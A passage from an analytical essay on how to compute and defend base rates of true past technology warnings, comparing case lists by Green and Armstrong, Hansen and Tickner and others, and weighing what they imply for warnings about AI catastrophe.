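| Carbon dioxide (1950s to 1979) | No | Yes | Yes | Side effect | No | 2 | True |

Five filters, each under three rules for the undetermined cases, give fifteen rates. The figures in brackets are Wilson intervals.

| Filter | Undetermined left out | Counted as true | Counted as false |
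|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 6 of 12: 50% (25–75%) | 8 of 14: 57% (33–79%) | 6 of 14: 43% (21–67%) |
| Builders only | 3 of 6: 50% (19–81%) | 5 of 8: 63% (31–86%) | 3 of 8: 38% (14–69%) |
| Novel and irreversible | 4 of 8: 50% (22–78%) | 5 of 9: 56% (27–81%) | 4 of 9: 44% (19–73%) |
| Novel, irreversible, own action | 0 of 1: 0% (0–79%) | 1 of 2: 50% (9–91%) | 0 of 2: 0% (0–66%) |
| The same, and within 20 years | 0 of 1: 0% (0–79%) | 1 of 2: 50% (9–91%) | 0 of 2: 0% (0–66%) |

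Requiring the technology to act by itself changes the rate the most. It cuts the nine cases to two, recombinant DNA and nanomachines, and lowers the rate from 50% to 0% if undetermined cases are excluded. Counting the nanomachines warning as true would bring the rate back to 50%. The time horizon makes no further difference, because both remaining warnings share it.

A single disputed coding could have the same effect. The warning about self-copying programs is excluded from the narrow subset only because people could clean and restart the infected computers. A coder who considered the files that owners never recovered might enter "irreversible" instead. Leaving out the nanomachines, the narrow rate would then be 1 of 2, or 50% again.

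In the wide set, the choice between mild and extreme versions of a warning changes the rate more than any filter or rule does. Several of the fourteen technologies prompted both. If a compiler picks the mild version wherever there is one, the warnings about alternating current, air bombing and the year 2000 fault all become true, and the rate is 9 of 13, or 69%. If the compiler picks the extreme version, the warning about an arms race is replaced by one about a nuclear war that destroys cities on both sides, which is undetermined. The warning about programs is replaced by one about a virus that stops most of the world's computers, which is false. The rate is then 4 of 11, or 36%. The gap between the two rates is 33 points, compared with 14 points for the rule on undetermined cases.

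### Weighting cases by similarity

A strict filter treats the arms race warning, which shares four of the five entries, exactly like the warning about railway madness, which shares two. It throws both out. The alternative is to keep every case and give the closer ones more weight:

weighted rate = sum of the weights of the true warnings / sum of all the weights

Weighted by number of matches, the true warnings in the fourteen-case set add up to 18, the false ones to 19 and the undetermined ones to 8. The rate is 18/37, or 49%, without the undetermined cases, 58% if they count as true and 40% if they count as false. These rates are within three points of the unweighted ones. Squaring the weights, so that a full match counts 25 and a match on two entries counts 4, gives 46%, 58% and 36%.

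Weighting has little effect here because even a poor match keeps a good deal of influence. The warning about alternating current matches the AI warning only on builder and date, yet it has two fifths of the weight of the warning about recombinant DNA. Counting matches assumes that all five features are equally important. Anyone who thinks the route to harm matters far more than the date would want different weights and would have to defend them.

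Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who also collected the 26 alarms behind the published rate of zero, developed a formal method for using similarity. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, call it structured analogies, and it goes like this:

- An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the case to forecast, ideally with advice from experts who have opposing biases.
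- The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
- Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, without yet asking how similar they are.
- The expert notes the similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10, and says which outcome it points to.
- The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast by a rule fixed beforehand, usually by taking the outcome of the highest-rated case.

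They tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid. Experts who used only their judgement picked the right outcome 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. That figure rose to 60% for those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though it is based on just 23 forecasts.

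The strongest support for a fixed rule comes from cases in which an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Green and Armstrong (2004) report 22 such cases in a working paper. The experts' forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, would have been right 45% of the time.

The working paper offers less support for weighting. Green and Armstrong tried three ways of combining all 210 analogies by their similarity ratings, and these were right 39% or 40% of the time. Counting the analogies for each outcome did just as well, at 40%, and using only the closest analogy did better, at 46%. With only eight conflicts, differences of this size could be luck, but the results are no reason to expect much from elaborate weights.

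Relying on the closest case is also risky. Green and Armstrong recount how American regulators approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine after comparing it with Milford Haven in Wales. The regulators considered only Milford Haven because they thought it the most comparable site, but it had not been operating long enough to prove itself safe. They had treated an undetermined case as a false alarm. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. In the fourteen-case set, the two closest cases are recombinant DNA and nanomachines, and only recombinant DNA has a verdict, so the closest-case rule would forecast that the AI warning is false based on one episode in the 1970s.

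In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that using a whole reference class of past private-equity deals produced better results than using a few deals that the decision maker knew well. In their study of film revenues, a method that combines a reference class with similarity beat standard regression models. Theising and Wied (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, apply the same approach to company sales.

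The method suits films and companies well because there are many of them and their revenue soon becomes known, so a forecaster can try different measures of similarity and keep the one that predicts best. There are few past technology warnings, and decades later nobody can say whether some of them were right. Until someone compiles a much longer list, nobody can check whether a given set of weights improves the forecast. Until then the weights are a matter of opinion, but writing them down lets other people change them.

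### Pulling a small subset's rate towards the wide one

Partial pooling keeps the strict filter but does not take a tiny subset at face value. It mixes the subset's record with the rate in a wider class:

pooled rate = (true warnings in the subset + weight × wide rate) / (warnings in the subset + weight)

The weight is the number of imaginary past cases that the wide rate counts as. Suppose a subset has 2 true warnings out of 2, the wide rate is 58% and the weight is 10. The pooled rate is (2 + 5.8)/(2 + 10) = 65%. The two real cases raise the rate from 58%, but it stays well below the subset's own rate of 100%.

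This is a standard Bayesian method. Brown and colleagues describe the general form, in which the statistician starts with some imaginary true and false cases and then adds the real ones. This calculation starts with 5.8 true cases and 4.2 false ones. The Jeffreys interval starts with only half a case of each, so its result depends almost entirely on the real cases.

The obvious difficulty is choosing the weight and the wide rate. For the same 2 out of 2, the three published rates give these results:

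| Weight | Wide rate 58% | Wide rate 32% | Wide rate 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 17% |
| 50 | 60% | 35% | 4% |

The ozone and climate warnings are a subset of this kind. They come from Hansen and Tickner's list, where the wide rate is 32%, so a weight of 10 gives 43%. Using Mazur's list as the wide class instead would give 65%. Pooling therefore does not solve the reference class problem, because a compiler who was unsure which narrow class to use must now choose a wide one as well.

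With a large dataset, the weight could be estimated from the cases. It should be large if warnings come true at much the same rate in every subset, because a small subset that looks different is then probably a fluke. If the true rates vary a lot, a small weight is better. Fourteen cases are far too few to tell how much the rates vary.

Pooling can also hide how few cases a subset contains. The narrowest subset in the fourteen-case set has 0 true warnings out of 1 when the nanomachines are left out. With the wide rate of 50% and a weight of 10, the pooled rate is 5/11, or 45%. Nearly all of that comes from warnings that do not match the AI warning, such as those about petrol, penicillin and trains. A sceptic could fairly object that this rate does not answer a question about technologies that act by themselves. A compiler who uses pooling should print the raw count next to the pooled rate.

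### Showing every result at once

The methods so far leave a compiler with dozens of defensible rates and a strong temptation to publish only one. Researchers in psychology and economics have the same problem when they analyse data. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) suggests running every specification that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely repeat another, and showing all the results in one figure. A specification is one complete set of choices about how to run an analysis.

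Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a disputed study which had found that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had written four letters, each proposing a different analysis that made the effect go away. Simonsohn's team identified five decisions that any analyst of the data had to make, such as which storms to leave out as outliers. Combining the reasonable options gave 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name. Most were in the direction the original study had reported, but only 37 of the 1,728 would have supported its finding.

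The figure's upper panel orders the estimates from lowest to highest. Under each estimate, the lower panel marks the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices go with high or low results.

The same can be done with the fourteen-case set. Requiring or ignoring each of the five entries in the AI profile makes 32 filters. Many of these keep exactly the same cases, because all three warnings about technologies that act by themselves also came from builders, described new harms and had near dates. Only 14 different subsets remain, and the three rules for undetermined cases turn them into 42 results:

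| Rate of true warnings | Results | Choices behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | Both require "own action" and "irreversible" |
| 25–33% | 8 | Six count undetermined cases as false |
| 38–44% | 10 | Six count undetermined cases as false |
| 50% | 13 | Mixed |
| 56–67% | 9 | Eight count undetermined cases as true |

The rates range from 0% to 67%, with a median of 50%. The right-hand column serves the same purpose as the lower panel. It shows that someone who quotes a rate above 50% has almost certainly counted the undetermined cases as true, and that the rate is zero only when one particular pair of requirements is applied.

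If a compiler may also require a "no" on a feature, the range widens to 0% to 100%. Keeping only harms expected after more than 20 years leaves the warnings about the ozone layer and carbon dioxide, both true, for a rate of 100%. Keeping only reversible harms from technologies that don't act by themselves leaves alternating current, railway madness and the year 2000 fault, none of which has a verdict of true, for a rate of 0%. Neither subset resembles the loss-of-control warning, so neither belongs on the curve. Simonsohn and colleagues state that researchers need not run analyses they consider invalid.

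A specification curve can show whether people disagree about which filters are valid, though it can't settle that disagreement. If a sceptic and a worried researcher accept the same filters, their curves will be nearly identical, and they can see that they had quoted different points on one curve. If they accept different filters, they can discuss those. Both can also commit to a full set of filters before looking at any verdicts, which is safer than committing to a single filter that may turn out to leave only one case.

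All 42 results reuse the same fourteen warnings, so the median is not necessarily the best estimate, and the 13 results of exactly 50% are not 13 independent confirmations. Simonsohn and colleagues handle this overlap by shuffling the data many times and checking how often chance alone produces a pattern as strong as the real one. A small version of that check shows that we can't conclude warnings about distant harm are especially reliable just because both of them proved true. Randomly assigning the six true and six false verdicts to the twelve settled cases would make both distant warnings true 23% of the time (6/12 × 5/11).

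### Why a rate of true warnings is not a probability of catastrophe

A compiler who follows every step and gets a rate of 50% would be wrong to announce a 50% chance of catastrophe from AI.

A group's rate can be a poor guide to a single case. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) had neither of Mazur's hallmarks of a valid warning: a scientific source and a lack of other health scares in the news. *Resources* notes that she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, for readers who remembered the alarms over cranberries and thalidomide. A filter based on Mazur's findings would have given her warning a low starting rate, yet Hansen and Tickner class DDT as a real risk.

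The rate also depends on how readily people give warnings. According to *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, 76% of tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms, and the National Weather Service aimed to reduce this to 70% by 2010. Suppose forecasters issue 100 warnings and tornadoes follow 24 of them. If they also issue 100 warnings in more doubtful weather, and 6 of those come true, the rate falls from 24% to 15% even though there are no fewer tornadoes. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular house will be hit, because a tornado anywhere in the warned area can make the warning true.

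The most serious problem is that a warning can count as true without a catastrophe, since a small harm is enough in Mazur's list and in Hansen and Tickner's. None of the six true warnings in the fourteen-case set foretold the end of humanity or of civilisation. Four of the other eight did: the burning atmosphere, the black hole, the nanomachines and the bombing of cities. Three of those are false and one is undetermined, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a true warning of extinction.

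Getting from one number to the other takes at least one more factor:

P(catastrophe) = P(the hazard is real) × P(it reaches catastrophic size, if it is real)

If a hazard has a 50% chance of being real, and a real hazard of this kind has a 4% chance of growing into a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe is 2%. If the second figure is 40%, the chance is 20%. The 4% and 40% figures are both invented, and the lists of past warnings provide almost no basis for choosing between them.

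## How optimists and pessimists have chosen favourable cases

Someone can pick past warnings to suit an argument without stating anything false. Suppose people gave 100 warnings, 30 of them true, and governments acted on 10 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. An optimist who collects examples of needless precautions will find the 10 false warnings that governments acted on. A pessimist who collects examples of ignored dangers will find the 20 true warnings that led to no action. The share of true warnings is 0% in the optimist's sample and 100% in the pessimist's, compared with 30% overall.

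Collections of both kinds exist, and people on both sides of the AI debate have used similar ones.

### Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms

To find alarms like the one over global warming, Green and Armstrong searched the literature and asked experts with different viewpoints for other cases of "widespread alarm over predictions of serious harm" that would be expensive to prevent. According to Green's *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011), this produced 71 proposals. The two researchers kept the 26 that had a known outcome and met three criteria:

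- The alarm rested on forecasts of a human catastrophe, caused by the effects of human activity on the physical environment.
- Experts, politicians and the media endorsed it.
- People called for strong action.

Green and Armstrong judged that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, which is where the published rate of zero comes from. Governments had acted in 23 cases and, in their view, had done harm in 20. *Forecasting global climate change* (Green and Armstrong, 2014) lists all 26 with a short reason for each verdict, and concludes that nobody needs to worry about climate change. They also forecast that the world's average temperature would stay within half a degree Celsius of its 2013 level for the rest of the century. By the main surface records, 2024 was already more than half a degree warmer than 2013.

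The first criterion excludes warnings about war and the side effects of medicines, so the list could not include nuclear weapons or thalidomide. Green and Armstrong also applied it inconsistently. Their list includes listeria in soft cheese, salmonella in British eggs and dioxin in Belgian chicken feed, which few people would call human catastrophes.

Someone compiling a stricter list might keep only the alarms about harm to most of the world. That leaves three forecasts of famine (by Thomas Malthus, Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome), one of a new ice age, and two of damage to the ozone layer, by supersonic airliners and by CFCs. The rate is still 0 of 6 on Green and Armstrong's verdicts. It rises to 1 of 6, or 17%, if the CFC warning counts as true, and to 1 of 4, or 25%, if the three famine forecasts also count as one warning.

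Even if all 26 verdicts were right, anywhere from 0% to 63% of the 71 proposals could have come true, depending on how many of the 45 rejected ones did.

To their credit, Green and Armstrong used a fixed, mechanical rule to turn the analogies into a forecast, and they invited others to submit ratings and further cases. But by their own account, they had already concluded that the climate alarm came from an anti-scientific political movement before they turned to analogies. People who already expect a particular answer can easily interpret a vague criterion to support it.

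In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) found the general approach appealing but disputed the two entries he knew something about, radon and power lines.

Gelman first objected to comparing climate change with power lines and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. People feared that power lines caused leukaemia in a small group of children, and radon was thought to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Both risks have clear limits, whereas people who warn about the climate talk of flooding Bangladesh and destroying Miami. Gelman accepted that small risks can teach us about large ones, as long as the forecaster explicitly includes the extrapolation in the model.

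Gelman's second objection was to the coding. Green and Armstrong gave a forecast 1 if it was accurate, 0 if the harm was minor or absent, and −1 if the effect went in the opposite direction. They gave radon −1, which would mean that radon in the home saves lives. They also gave power lines −1, though Gelman's impression was that experts see no effect, which would be 0. One commenter on his post, who thought radon should get a 1, pointed to studies that found more lung cancer near the level at which the US government advises homeowners to act. Another noticed that only one of the four labels for government policy (harmful, ineffective, uncertain and effective) was favourable.

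Gelman disputed both of the entries he examined, which is a bad sign for the other 24. If Green and Armstrong had miscoded only six of the 26, two entries picked at random would both be wrong about 5% of the time (6/26 × 5/25). Gelman's choice wasn't random, since he chose subjects he knew, but that shouldn't make the entries much more likely to be wrong.

### Separating the choice of cases from the verdicts

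Ten of the 26 alarms have a fairly close counterpart among the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner judged. Hansen and Tickner didn't accept any of the ten as a false positive. They classed seven as real risks, two as undecided and one as never regulated. Three of the seven show how such a disagreement can arise:

| Warning | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner | Are they judging the same claim? |
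|---|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | False, because any effect on lung cancer is small or absent | Real risk | Yes |
| Mercury in fish | False, because the official "safe" level was far too low | Real risk | Partly. One pair judged a figure, the other whether a hazard exists |
| DDT | False, because research did not support the fear of cancer | Real risk | Probably not. The second list's entry is "DDT and malaria" |

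The warning about mercury in fish can defensibly be classed as either a false alarm or a justified warning. In 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that 630,000 babies a year were at risk of damage to the brain and nervous system. Green (2011), in *Warnings too vivid to be true*, objects that "at risk" only meant that the mother's blood contained more mercury than an unjustifiably low limit, which 74% of Japanese women of childbearing age exceed. This criticises the number but doesn't show that mercury in fish is harmless. In the 1950s, fish contaminated by a chemical factory poisoned thousands of people at Minamata in Japan.

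The two groups of researchers also apply very different standards to warnings. Hansen and Tickner require only a hazard and some exposure to it. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, told a US House subcommittee that alarm over warming requires scientific forecasts of three things: a substantial long-term rise in temperature, serious net harm from it, and regulations that would do more good than doing nothing. A warning can be right about the harm and still fail this test because the proposed regulations are poor.

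Changing the verdicts but keeping the cases shows how much of the difference the verdicts explain. Besides the three cases in the table, Hansen and Tickner class acid rain, ozone loss, lung cancer from second-hand smoke and asbestos in schools as real risks. With those seven verdicts, Green and Armstrong's rate rises from 0% to 27% (7 of 26). Green and Armstrong's list also includes leaded petrol, with the comment that no scientific evidence shows harm from exhaust fumes in practice. Decades of research contradict this, and counting that warning as true raises the rate to 31% (8 of 26).

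Hansen and Tickner's own rate is 32%, so most of the gap between "zero" and "about a third" could come from the verdicts. The close match is partly luck, since the two lists have different cases and the DDT and asbestos entries don't quite correspond. The opposite swap has less effect. If Hansen and Tickner adopted Green and Armstrong's verdicts on the seven shared hazards and on global warming, their rate would fall only to 20 of 88, or 23%, because most of the other risks they judged real are not on Green and Armstrong's list.

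Neither pair is always the better judge of past warnings. Green and Armstrong dismiss the CFC warning partly because the sea releases far more chlorine than people ever put into CFCs. But rain washes most sea salt out of the lower atmosphere, while CFCs last long enough to reach the ozone layer. On power lines, Green and Armstrong seem closer to the evidence than Hansen and Tickner, who still treat the harm from electromagnetic fields as undecided after thousands of studies.

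Some of Green and Armstrong's verdicts depend on picking the extreme version of a warning. They count the alarm over mad cow disease as false because some people forecast 10 million deaths by 2010, while suspected deaths never exceeded 28 a year. Most scientists now accept the milder warning that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef, though Green and Armstrong call the link unconfirmed.

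### Optimists who apply the record to AI

Grady and Castro compared generative AI with earlier technologies that gave the public new and cheaper kinds of content. Their rule excludes five of the six true warnings in the fourteen-case set, those about the nuclear arms race, leaded petrol, the ozone layer, penicillin and carbon dioxide. It also excludes all six false warnings, so it doesn't single out true ones. But it removes nearly every technology that could kill large numbers of people. A compiler who dropped the requirement about content, but still required a technology to have a wide range of functions, would have to include nuclear technology and synthetic chemistry, and the record would look much less reassuring.

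The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, used a looser rule in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic. He gave electric lighting, cars and radio as examples, and pointed readers to the newspaper clippings in Pessimists Archive. His examples are technologies that most people now use and like. Few people would think of asbestos or leaded petrol when asked to name a technology that once caused a panic, because manufacturers in most countries have stopped selling them.

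Even his examples look different if someone compiling cases judges the claims people made instead of the technologies. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so anyone who warned that cars would kill large numbers of people was right, even if cars are worth having.

Andreessen conceded that many new technologies have had bad results and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. His main reply to the fear of extinction was that AI is computer code that people own and control, and that it has no drive to survive because it did not evolve. Whether that argument is right doesn't depend on the history of panics.

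Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium uses cases closer to the warning that AI will end humanity. He collects predictions that industrial technology would soon destroy civilisation, but only those that frightened the general public. The first case that meets this rule dates from after the First World War. He leaves out the Victorian worry that Britain would run out of coal, because it interested few people besides intellectuals. He also sets aside engineered pandemics, self-copying nanomachines and disasters at particle colliders.

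Leaving out those fears doesn't help his case, since none of them has come true either. Popularity is also a flawed test because it can change while the claim stays the same. By his account, fear of AI reached the public only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He would therefore have left the same argument about runaway AI off his list in 2021 and included it in 2023, though becoming popular can't have changed its chance of being right.

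His other requirement, that the prediction be about the end of civilisation, guarantees a success rate of zero, because he could not have published the essay if one of these predictions had come true. Including predictions of mass death would change the result. Landau-Taylor himself credits some writers of the 1920s and 1930s with foreseeing the bombing of cities. The banker Ivan Bloch's 1898 warning would also count. He predicted that modern rifles and artillery would turn a war between the great powers into a long stalemate that ruined economies and brought revolution, which is a fair description of 1914 to 1918.

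He also counts the fear of pollution among the failures, although he writes that most wealthy countries ordered industry to clean up in the 1970s. It is therefore unclear at best whether the fear was mistaken, since nobody knows how bad the pollution would have become without the cleanup.

Landau-Taylor grants that each prediction needs judging on its merits, but he thinks they share the flaw of leaping from showing that a disaster is possible in principle to claiming that it will happen soon. This would be a useful feature to record for each case, but he looks for it only in predictions that failed. Leo Szilard made the same leap about nuclear chain reactions, and the atomic bomb followed within twelve years.

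### Pessimists who start from disasters

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a volume of fourteen case studies. It included only hazards that caused real harm and that had prompted early warnings which people in authority failed to act on in time, so every warning in it was true by design. It has chapters on asbestos, CFCs, sulphur dioxide (the main cause of acid rain) and mad cow disease, all of which are on Green and Armstrong's list of false alarms.

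The editors' unsuccessful appeal to industry for cases of needless precaution was reasonable and gave their critics a chance to object, but it was a weak test of how common false alarms are. When Hansen and Tickner and their colleagues later searched for themselves, they found four false alarms that met a strict definition. Adding those four to the fourteen case studies would lower the share of warnings that proved right from 100% to 78%. The share would fall further if the definition also included false alarms on which regulators had not acted.

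Counting only warnings that led regulators to act tends to leave out weak ones. Hansen and Tickner write that agencies are slow to regulate because an agency that acknowledges a hazard must then act on it, the affected industry may accuse it of causing hysteria, and courts and cost-benefit rules add delay. They give this as part of the reason they found so few false positives. It also means their finding can't show how many false warnings people gave.

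Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, turned such cases into a test in *Warnings* (2017). They first describe seven disasters that an expert had foreseen, including the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They then use these cases to list signs that a warning deserves attention. Some are traits of the person giving the warning, such as technical expertise, reliance on data and a strong sense of personal responsibility. Others are features of the response, such as officials rejecting the warning because nothing like it has happened before. Finally, Clarke and Eddy look for these signs in seven warnings that were still unresolved, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's about AI.

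The study of seven disasters left out experts who had the same traits but were wrong. Without them, nobody can tell whether a trait is a sign of a true warning or is just common among people who give warnings. Suppose all the true warners relied on data. If 90% of false warners did too, finding this trait raises the probability that a warning is true from 5% to only about 5.5%. If 20% of false warners did, the probability rises from 5% to about 21%. The seven disasters show how many true warners relied on data, but not how many false warners did.

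Experts for the missing group, those whose warnings were wrong, are easy to find. At the first Earth Day, in 1970, the ecologist Kenneth Watt extrapolated twenty years of falling temperatures and said that the world would be eleven degrees colder by 2000 if the trend continued. He was a professor with data, and Green and Armstrong quote him as an example of a confident expert who was wrong. Meredith Whitney, a banking analyst and one of Clarke and Eddy's own experts, belongs in both groups. In 2007 she correctly warned that Citigroup was in trouble. In 2010, when her character and methods can hardly have changed much, she predicted between 50 and 100 large defaults by American cities and counties within a year, and nothing close to that happened.

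Clarke and Eddy could reply that their test is for deciding which warnings to investigate, and that investigating a false warning does little harm compared with missing a disaster. That is a good reason to use a lenient test, but a warning that passes a lenient test is still quite likely to be false.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use history differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they support parts of the argument with past failures. They use the Chernobyl accident to illustrate a process that can run out of control faster than its operators can react, lost space probes to illustrate systems that nobody can reach for repairs after launch, and leaded petrol to illustrate how people talk themselves into ignoring a danger.

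A case qualifies only if something went badly wrong for a reason that resembles a problem with AI. This excludes reactors that ran for forty years without a serious accident. It also excludes the two Voyager probes, which no mechanic could reach after their launch in 1977 and which were still sending back data decades later. Including every reactor and every probe would show that engineers often prevent serious reactor accidents and often keep probes working without physical repairs.

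This would weaken the illustrations more than the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't calculate a rate from them. They could also answer that engineers learned to build good reactors and probes by losing some early ones, and that nobody would be left to learn from a superhuman AI that went wrong. That reply is serious, but it relies on their claim that the first failure would be fatal, which none of the historical cases supports.

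Other people defend the AI warning by explaining why each of the sceptics' favourite examples is different. Victorian doctors thought trains might cause madness, but did not expect them to end the world. People in New York feared electrocution, for good reason. The collider frightened some outsiders but not the physicists. Programmers knew how to repair the year 2000 fault, and did. Nuclear power stations threatened the areas around them but not the whole species.

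These differences are real, and they show that some popular comparisons are poor. But they give three separate reasons for rejecting a comparison: the size of the harm, who was worried, and whether anyone knew a solution. Someone who can choose among several reasons after seeing each case will nearly always find one that applies.

The examples are also the ones sceptics happen to mention, which tend to be famous and slightly silly. Applying the same three reasons to less famous cases gives a different result. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air were builders worried about the end of the world, and so was Drexler when he wrote about self-copying nanomachines. Neither danger had a tested remedy at the start. The recombinant DNA warning resembles the AI warning at least in who was worried. Two of these three warnings are false and one is undetermined, so the claim that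 no false alarm resembles the AI warning holds only if the list leaves them out.

### What a single example proves

Sceptics often argue from a single story, such as that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be fine. One reply is that this proves only that warnings can be wrong, which everyone already knew. People also worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol. Anyone who treats one failed scare as typical has to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers.

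The same reply applies to stories that support warnings about AI. For example, Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic power shows only that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible.

How much a false warning proves depends on how it was chosen. Suppose one view is that 90% of warnings are false and another is that 50% are. A sceptic who searches a hundred warnings for a false one will almost certainly find one on either view, so the example doesn't favour either. If the sceptic instead picks one warning at random and it is false, that result is 1.8 times as likely on the first view (0.9/0.5). Ten random picks that all turn out false are about 357 times as likely (1.8¹⁰), which is strong evidence for the first view.

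A sceptic's best answer is therefore to count how many past warnings proved accurate and how many did not. Collins and Collins partly do this in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, a reply to the blogger, by comparing doomsday predictions of both kinds, which is clearly better than telling one story. They also stress that legitimate concerns come with solutions people can act on. That may help in deciding which warnings to spend money on, but a danger can be real before anyone knows what to do about it, as with CFCs in 1974, when many of their uses had no tested substitute.

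Sceptics can fairly add that their opponents haven't counted how often past warnings were right either. Tobacco and leaded petrol are hand-picked examples too, and neither a list of neglected dangers nor a list of silly panics is a random sample.

### Checks that expose a favourable choice

The easiest way to check a rule for judging past warnings is to apply it to a case that weakens one's own argument. Someone who refuses to count the year 2000 fault as a false alarm, because programmers repaired it, must also accept that the full predicted loss of ozone was never confirmed, since governments banned most CFCs before it could happen. An optimist who calls the pollution warnings false because industry cleaned up must accept that a future AI warning could be counted as false because people took it seriously. If the rule seems unfair in these cases, it probably influenced the original conclusion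 more than its author realised.

Letting opponents nominate cases catches omissions that the compiler would miss. Green and Armstrong asked experts with different viewpoints, and the European agency's editors asked industry, but both could still reject the suggestions. It would be better to include every nomination that meets the written rule, and to publish the rejected ones with the reason for each. Readers could then see whether a criterion such as "human catastrophe" had excluded a true warning about medicine but admitted a case about soft cheese.

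Nominations can't supply a base rate of true warnings, however. If each side nominates twenty cases and picks well, the list will contain about twenty true warnings and twenty false ones, whatever the real proportion is. The list can still help test whether a feature separates true warnings from false ones. To estimate the base rate, the compiler needs a source that neither side controls, such as every warning about a new technology that one journal or newspaper printed between two fixed dates.

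Coding the warnings without knowing the verdicts would have helped most with tests like Clarke and Eddy's. A coder who has just read how New Orleans flooded will easily see signs of expertise and responsibility in the man who predicted it. To prevent this, one person can prepare extracts from the original warnings, without names or outcomes, and mix true and false ones. A second person codes the features. A third, who hasn't seen the codes, judges whether each warning was followed by harm of a stated size. This won't work for the atomic bomb, which every coder will recognise, but it should work for most pesticides and food additives.

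Each verdict needs two judges who disagree about the subject. The ten shared hazards suggest that a list judged only by Green and Armstrong would get different verdicts from one judged only by Hansen and Tickner, whichever cases were included. If both pairs judged the same written claim, such as "radon in homes causes at least a thousand deaths a year in the United States", they could at least find out whether they disagree about radon or about what counts as a true warning.

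Publishing the rule before counting makes it harder to adjust the criteria afterwards. The published copy should be dated and include the profile of the AI warning, the source of cases and the standard for verdicts. It should be specific enough for a stranger to apply, since terms like "widely popular" and "catastrophe" can be interpreted in many ways even if they were published in advance. An outsider can then pick five cases at random and code them again. Gelman's blog post identified a problem from just two entries.
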